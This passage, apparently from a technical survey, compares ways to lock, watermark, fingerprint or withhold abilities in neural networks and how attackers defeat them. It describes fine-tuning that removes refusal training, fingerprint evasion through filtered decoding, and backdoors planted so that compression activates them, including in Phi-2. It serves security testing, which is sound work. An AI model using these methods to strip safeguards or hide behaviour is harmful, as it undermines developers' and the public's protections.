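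The LoRA adapters in these experiments contain the restricted knowledge. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and then trained one adapter per topic on a mixture of general and restricted text. Each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module, which meant a rank of about 128 for the model with 800 million weights. This approach also takes as much computation as one training run, so the fivefold saving is not unique to GRAM.

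LoRA also has a security advantage because, if the labels are right, its base has never learned from restricted text, whereas GRAM's core has. In one run of each method at 200 million weights, with the better of two training procedures, LoRA scored 0.61 on withheld topics and GRAM scored 0.69. GRAM did better on permitted topics (1.11 against 0.90) and on general text (0.99 against 0.94).

Whether the modules are low-rank seems to matter little. In a model with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues also built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, and in another test they replaced the LoRA adapters on the filtered base with small GRAM-style modules. The results depended mainly on whether the modules were trained alongside the core or after it. A developer could therefore use low-rank offsets with gradient routing.

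The two methods differ more when several modules are on. With all four on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone. Adding four LoRA adapters made results worse in every category. Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation, but one possibility is that each adapter also learned a correction for general text, since half of its training batches were general, and the sum applies that correction four times. They do not report rescaling the sum, a step that helped with refusal adapters.

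GRAM also withheld topics better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this on models of 400 million weights by removing the labels from half of the data. The filtered model and the LoRA base treated all unlabelled text as general, so they learned from the restricted half of it. GRAM ran and updated every part on unlabelled text. With all modules off, it scored 0.60 on withheld topics, against 0.85 for both alternatives. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

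This is the strongest evidence for choosing GRAM over LoRA, because nobody can label a web-scale dataset perfectly. However, the missing labels were random. A real classifier would probably miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as virology in an unusual format, and the module might then have few labelled examples of it. Roland and colleagues also made each module about an eighth of its usual size relative to the core for this test.

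### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data in proportion. They kept the restricted text at 1% of the general text and left only the virology module on. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and all three scored lower on withheld topics as the models grew. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar trend with a related measure, finding that loss on the filtered topic falls more slowly with extra compute.

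The measure is relative, though. Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models are still better at the withheld topics in absolute terms, and the danger from misuse depends on absolute ability.

Resistance to fine-tuning also appeared to improve with model size, but the attack used the same half a million tokens on every model. That is about 22% of the virology text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. A fairer test would increase the attacker's data along with model size.

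The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's score on virology at 5 billion weights was unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in procedure. Each training step adds up updates from several small batches. In the smaller GRAM models, the updates from general text had leaked into the modules and diluted what they learned. The largest model did not have this problem, but it was still trained with the extra repetition of restricted text that had compensated for it in the smaller models.

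### Relearning with more data

Half a million tokens is little data for retraining a missing ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) let the attacker train until the knowledge returned. The paper used an earlier form of gradient routing to remove biology from a Wikipedia model with 254 million weights, which slowed general learning by 5% to 6%. The attacker needed 92 million biology tokens to bring the loss on biology back to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data. It took the same number for a model trained on strictly filtered data, but only 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology after training.

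The attacker mixed in an equal amount of other text, so the attack used about 5% as many tokens as the original training. Other results suggest that less training can be enough. In *DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical knowledge throughout pretraining, the two largest models reached the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after fine-tuning that amounted to less than 0.08% of pretraining. Models trained on filtered data needed even less. Matching filtering is therefore a useful standard for a module, but fine-tuning can still restore the knowledge in a model that meets it.

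A developer could also publish one file for everyone. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a key that rearranges a small subset of the weights to unlock restricted abilities. Like the locks that withhold a few weights, this method depends on keeping a small key secret.

### Overlapping knowledge, later training and real tasks

Some dangerous abilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them. If designing a pathogen mostly takes ordinary molecular biology, removing a virology module leaves most of the ability in the core. A user can also paste virology papers into the prompt. Roland and colleagues reply that the developer of a closed model can monitor what users supply, and that the user needs computing power to process millions of tokens. Nobody can monitor the prompts if the weights are published.

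Roland and colleagues did not test the effect of training a GRAM model to follow instructions, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. They also measured only loss, so it is unknown how much worse the model becomes at practical work in virology or cybersecurity. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. REX copies the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. Further training on hazardous text then updates only the copies, while training on general text updates only the originals. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and runs a light unlearning step on the remaining model.

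On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, by 48.4 points, while MMLU changed by less than 3 points. Further training on 250 million tokens raised the WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing unlearning method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But REX runs this further training with the copies attached and deletes them afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge. The result is encouraging for a developer's own later training, but it does not show how the public version, which has no copies, would respond to a recipient's fine-tuning.

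Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, measured how much a private module adds for authorised users. They froze a public model and trained extra private experts to use software tools. On one test, success rose from 50.7% to 72.0%, while a LoRA adapter of the same size reached 70.7%. On another, the private experts made no measurable difference. The system guarantees that the private experts do not run without authorisation, provided the server is secure, but Huang and Singh do not claim that the public model lacks the ability to use tools.

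### Isolating millions of sources

A separate module for each topic is practical for four topics, or for the 20 that Roland and colleagues tried on children's stories, but not for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead gives each document a random selection of neurons from a shared pool. The model has a billion weights and was trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000. An article's title seeds a random-number generator, which picks 100 neurons from the pool. Two articles share an average of 1.25 of these neurons.

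Unlike GRAM, this method never stops the shared neurons from learning. If a fact appears in only one article, updates from all the other articles keep interfering with what the shared neurons learn about it. The article's own neurons face less interference, so they learn the fact first and leave the shared neurons little error to correct.

To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues replace its selection with that of the most similar article. They measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to the average probability of plausible wrong answers. This ratio fell sharply for facts found only in the removed article, as it did in a model retrained without the article. It hardly changed for facts found in several articles. Two unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. Their model averaged 56.0% accuracy on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary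 model.

In a second experiment, the seven Harry Potter books shared one selection. With that selection switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. Ordinary unlearning, by contrast, was reversed by ten steps of fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives later training such as instruction tuning.

The method is better suited to deletion requests on a developer's own server than to restricting a published file. If the neurons are only switched off, anyone with the weights and the code can work out which ones were selected from the article's title and switch them back on, unless the seed also includes a secret. Setting the neurons to zero prevents this, but each neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles. Deleting 55 articles this way would erase about half of the pool, since (1 − 100/8,000)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5.

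## Testing removal and measuring cost

A failed attack shows only that one method did not work at one level of effort. Fan and colleagues judged their passports safe because their own attack fell short, but a later attack by Chen and colleagues worked better with a tenth of the images.

### A test in six steps

1. List what the attacker holds: the weights, the original model, data and computing power.
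2. Run the model with the right key, with wrong keys and with no key.
3. Tell the attacker how the method works, but not the key.
4. Raise the attacker's budget in steps, until the attack succeeds or costs as much as training a new model.
5. Measure the model's quality after every attack.
6. Train a new model on the attacker's data and compare the two.

Two tests of the same scheme can give opposite results if they assume attackers with different resources, so the tester has to specify those resources first. Aramoon and colleagues assume a thief with skill and computing power but much less data than the owner, since a thief with all the data could train the model without stealing it. Liu and colleagues separate ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning for a new task, from deliberate removal. A watermark that survives ordinary changes can still fail against deliberate removal.

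Running the model with the correct key measures how much performance legitimate users lose, and running it without a key shows whether the lock works at all. Running it with wrong keys shows whether the model needs the correct key or just any key. One *SpanKey* classifier was less accurate without a key, but wrong keys worked almost as well as the correct one.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how much the attacker knows. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) identifies a model by which word of a secret pair it is more likely to output after an optimised prompt. An attacker who knew the prompts and the pairs could escape detection completely by fine-tuning. Evasion was much less successful when the attacker knew the method but not the pairs, and almost always failed when the attacker knew only the general idea. The middle case is the fairest test, because attackers can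 learn a published method and only the key can stay secret.

Testing with a larger attack budget reveals which defences only slow an attacker down. At a false positive rate of 1%, Xue and colleagues could detect 43% of OpenMark's texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, but only 17% after 1,500. Safety training shows a similar pattern. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

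An attack that ruins the model is no use to a thief, so the tester needs to set how much quality the model can lose before the attack counts as a failure. Comparing the attacked model with a new one trained on the same data then shows how much the stolen file helped. For example, 50 examples unlocked *SpanKey*'s digit classifier but were too few to train a good new one. For a withheld ability, the natural comparison is a model that never saw the topic, as in GRAM's recovery test.

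### False alarms, many keys and small samples

Whether a watermark has survived depends on the detection threshold, which depends on how unmarked models behave. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared eleven watermarks for image classifiers and found that the original papers gave no method for setting the threshold. They therefore tested 100 random 100-bit keys per scheme on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models (1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes). They chose thresholds that about 5% of unmarked models would pass.

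For Uchida's watermark, the threshold was 58% of the bits on both datasets. This is the threshold expected if each bit matches by chance, like a coin toss. The number of matches in 100 bits then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. For Blackmarks, which reads its bits from a model's answers to altered images, the threshold was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on ImageNet. An owner who used the 58% threshold for Blackmarks would therefore wrongly claim more than 5% of unrelated ImageNet models, and probably far more. Even 5% is too high for an accusation of theft, but a stricter threshold would make the marks easier to remove.

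Checking many keys also raises the risk of a false match, as with MOLM's user keys. For N independent checks with a false positive rate of p each, the risk is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 100 independent keys is tested with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 63%. Keeping that chance at 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% per key. Similarly, when an attack is tried with 40 settings and the scores are noisy, the best score is usually a little too high, so the tester should measure that setting again on new data.

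Small samples can make a weak lock look perfect. Suppose a tester tries 20 wrong keys and none of them opens the lock. If a share p of all wrong keys would open it, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05,  so  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

A lock that one wrong key in seven can open would still pass this test about once in 20 attempts. The limit falls slowly as the number of trials grows, and for large samples it is close to 3 divided by that number:

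| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*iSeal* (2025), which fingerprints language models with an encrypted signal, tests resistance to key guessing by trying three keys. Three failed guesses would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

The trials must also be independent. Running 1,000 images with one wrong key gives a good estimate for that key but little information about other keys. The calculation also does not cover an attacker who searches for a key, because keys found by training are not a random sample.

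### Eleven image watermarks under the same attacks

Lukas and colleagues' study was an early attempt to test many watermarks against the same attacks. It included the schemes of Uchida and colleagues and of Adi and colleagues. Some attacks altered the images before classification, some edited or fine-tuned the weights, and others trained a new network on the marked model's outputs. An attack succeeded if the watermark fell below its threshold and the model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy.

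A watermark might fail only because the tester configured it badly. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried several settings for each watermark and each attack. For each watermark setting, they found the successful attack that preserved the most model accuracy. They then chose the setting for which this accuracy was lowest.

No watermark withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could remove each one while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the eleventh. Results on one dataset did not predict results on the other. No single attack removed every mark on ImageNet, but a combination of transfer learning and label smoothing did. Transfer learning starts from a public network trained on different images and teaches it to copy the stolen model's answers. Label smoothing makes the copied answers less certain.

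Uchida's watermark shows why the attacker should know the method. It survived every standard edit to the weights, but not an attack that Lukas and colleagues designed for it. The owner reads the bits from the average filter W̄, so the attacker replaces each filter Wᵢ with

Wᵢ − λ₁W̄ − λ₂A

where A is random noise, and then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. Without the noise, the new average is (1 − λ₁)W̄. In the toy example from the section on weight signatures, the three totals were 0.25, −0.45 and 0.20, which gave the message 101. With λ₁ = 1.5, they become −0.125, 0.225 and −0.10, and the message is 010. An owner could recognise an exactly reversed message, which is as unlikely to occur by chance as a perfect match. Setting λ₁ = 1 avoids this by making the average zero, so that the noise determines the bits.

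The attacks were cheap in absolute terms. Training the ImageNet classifier took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost $43, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. An attack that copied the model's answers needed at least 500,000 ImageNet images to succeed. An attacker with that many suitable images mostly needs the stolen model to label them. The share of the training cost matters more for large models. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million, according to Liu and colleagues, and 23% of that would be over $23 million.

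Lukas and colleagues found that embedding some watermarks could make a classifier unlearn a whole class. On ImageNet this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so they recommend checking each class separately.

### Independent tests on language models

The cross-method test by Gloaguen and colleagues found no durable watermark for generated text. Other researchers have tested ways to recognise the model itself. An owner can train a language model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then ask suspected copies the same question. Researchers usually call this question and answer a fingerprint, although the owner adds it on purpose and keeps it secret, as with a watermark. Other fingerprints use a strange prompt that the unaltered model already answers in a distinctive way.

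Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten fingerprinting schemes of both kinds. They assume a thief who has the weights, knows the method but not the secret pairs, and offers the model to users through an online service. Most of the attacks change the code that runs the model and leave the weights alone. A model trained to give a fixed answer assigns that answer an unusually high probability, so the thief's code blocks the most likely token near the start of a reply whenever its probability is suspiciously high. To counter fingerprints that use strange prompts, the code refuses any input to which a small language model assigns a very low probability.

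For eight of the schemes, every fingerprint query failed. For the other two, 94% and 65% failed. The paper's abstract calls this a complete bypass of all ten, which overstates the last two results. An owner with 128 fingerprints would still get about eight matches in one case and 45 in the other, which could identify the model if unrelated models rarely match. The eight complete failures are more convincing because the thief's users lose little performance. Against one early scheme, blocking every fingerprint lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks by less than 5%. Nasery and colleagues argue that training the model to assign lower probability to its secret answers would not solve the problem, because fine-tuning erases weaker fingerprints more easily.

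Some methods detect whether two models are related by comparing their natural traits, which requires no key and no change to the weights. *SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (2025) tests eight such methods on 1,937 pairs of models, many of them related by fine-tuning, merging or compression. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two methods that compare weights directly detected 94.3% and 99.2% of related pairs. The four that rely only on queries detected between 22.7% and 35.6%.

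The query methods' overall accuracy was between 82% and 89%, which looks much better but may be little better than always answering "unrelated". The models come from seven families, and if the families are about equally large, only one pair in seven is related, so always answering "unrelated" would be right 86% of the time.

Given these results, an owner who can read a suspect's weights may not need a weight signature to recognise the model. A key is still useful for telling one customer's copy from another's and for showing who registered a claim first.

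Locks have had less independent testing. Chen and colleagues and Basak and colleagues each broke other groups' locks, but nobody appears to have put a wide range of keyed locks through the same attacks. In the closest large test, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models that were trained to refuse harmful requests but had no key. They used nine kinds of attack, including fine-tuning and changes to internal states. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered a general-knowledge score by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most harmful attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests.

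Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences against tampering. One defence came from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which had described its method as the first to withstand its own rigorous tests. Hossain and colleagues used the weights the defences' developers had published, so a faulty reconstruction cannot explain the failures. The one-example unlocking described earlier suggests that password locks, which also rely on trained behaviour, share this weakness.

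### How small a change can alter an answer

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest change to a layer's weights that produces a chosen change in the output. Suppose the last layer turns an internal state z into scores Wz, and the attacker wants to change the scores by d. The offset must then satisfy ΔW z = d. If a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, it can stretch z by at most that factor, so the size of ΔW must be at least |d|/|z|. One offset reaches this minimum:

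ΔW = d zᵀ / |z|²

This offset has rank one. Take z = (3, 4) and two classes with scores of 2 and 1. Lowering the first score by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 produces a tie, and the smallest offset that does this is

```
| -0.06  -0.08 |
|  0.06   0.08 |
```

Its size is 0.14, and anything slightly larger in the same direction changes the answer. For an earlier layer, d is the change in that layer's output that makes the later layers produce the desired scores. The formula is exact if the later layers are invertible near that point. If an exact solution exists, an offset of rank at most k can change the answers to k inputs while keeping the other answers in a given set fixed. A low-rank offset can therefore add or remove a few secret responses.

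In a five-layer test network, the formula gave 0.104 as the minimum change needed in the fourth layer to alter one answer. The smallest successful change found by training was 0.110.

A second result covers changes to several layers at once. Let γ be the right class's lead over its closest competitor, and L the fastest rate at which the scores can change with the weights. The answer can change only if

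γ ≤ √2 · L · |Δθ|

For one image in a ResNet-18 classifier, γ was 2.55 and L about 564, so the weights had to change by at least 0.0032 before the classifier's answer could change. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, and the answer stayed the same. The answer first changed at 17% pruning, when the weights had changed by 0.0914, almost 29 times the minimum. Evans and Tanner call the threshold provable, but they estimated L from the slope at single points, and a strict guarantee requires the steepest slope anywhere between the old and new weights.

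The bound can show that a small edit does not change a particular answer, but not that a lock is safe, because an attacker can make changes much larger than the minimum.

### Hidden behaviour that compression switches on

Low-rank compression writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms and drops the smallest. This usually has little effect on the model, but a dishonest developer can train a model in which the small terms suppress a hidden behaviour. Suppose that, for images with a secret mark, the large terms favour the wrong class by 2 and the small terms favour the right class by 3. The full model then classifies these images correctly by a margin of 1, but compression removes the small terms, so the compressed model picks the wrong class by a margin of 2.

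Evans and Tanner built such models by adding a white square to 20% of the training images. Training rewarded the full model for classifying these images correctly and the compressed model for putting them in a chosen class. They did the same for pruning and for lower numerical precision, repeating earlier work. These are the results for VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with a separate model for each kind of compression:

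| Compression | Accuracy before | After | Marked images put in chosen class before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer cut from rank 10 to 8 | 85.9% | 85.1% | 10.1% | 96.2% |
| Smallest 10% of weights removed | 86.2% | 85.9% | 12.2% | 91.6% |
| Weights stored at 4 bits | 86.5% | 83.9% | 12.8% | 90.3% |

With ten classes, about 10% of images belong in the chosen class anyway, so the behaviour was almost invisible before compression. It was harder to hide in Phi-2, the largest language model tested, which gave the planted answer 45.5% of the time before compression and 86% after compression from rank 2,560 to 1,500. Phi-2's ordinary accuracy before compression was 84.0%, compared with 91.5% for a model with an openly active backdoor.

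Someone has to plant the behaviour during training. Compression then acts as a switch that anyone can operate without a secret, often by accident. Testers therefore need to repeat their checks on every compressed version that people are likely to run.

Compression can also weaken a legitimate watermark. Zhao and colleagues report that storing a MarkTune model at 8 bits reduced detection from 96.4% to 75.4% at a false positive rate of 1%, while perplexity rose only from 5.04 to 5.27. The AUC fell only from 0.995 to 0.981, so reporting the AUC alone would have hidden most of the loss.

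### The main families compared

For each scheme, the table lists the access that the designers assumed an attacker would have, and the easiest known way for someone with the released files to get around it. The effort this takes is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, since an easier attack may exist.

| Family | Where the key lives | Access assumed | Cheapest known removal | Utility cost |
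|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight signatures | Owner's secret matrix | Weights | Reorder and rescale units | Usually under 1 point of accuracy |
| Function-preserving copies | Order and scale of units | Weights | Shuffle again | Rounding differences |
| Random noise for text | Merged noise | Weights | Fine-tune on web text | Perplexity up 2% to 6% |
| Low-rank text marks | Merged offset | Weights, not originals | Restore a public last layer | Perplexity up 15% to 48% |
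| Keyed image adapters (MOLM) | Choice of adapters | Images only | Detach the adapters | Faint pixel changes |
| Hidden or altered weights | Correct weight values | Weights | Fine-tune (partial recovery) | Little once unlocked |
| Passports and injected signals | Signal fed to a layer | Weights | Fine-tune on 50 examples (digits) | Passport queries 10% to 30% slower |
| Password locks | Text in the prompt | Mostly queries | Fine-tune on one good example | From none to severe |
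| Refusal adapters | Customer's account | Queries | Run the base model alone | Up to 15 points on open features |
| Removable modules | Withheld weights | Weights without the module | Retrain on the topic | About 6% more weights per active module |
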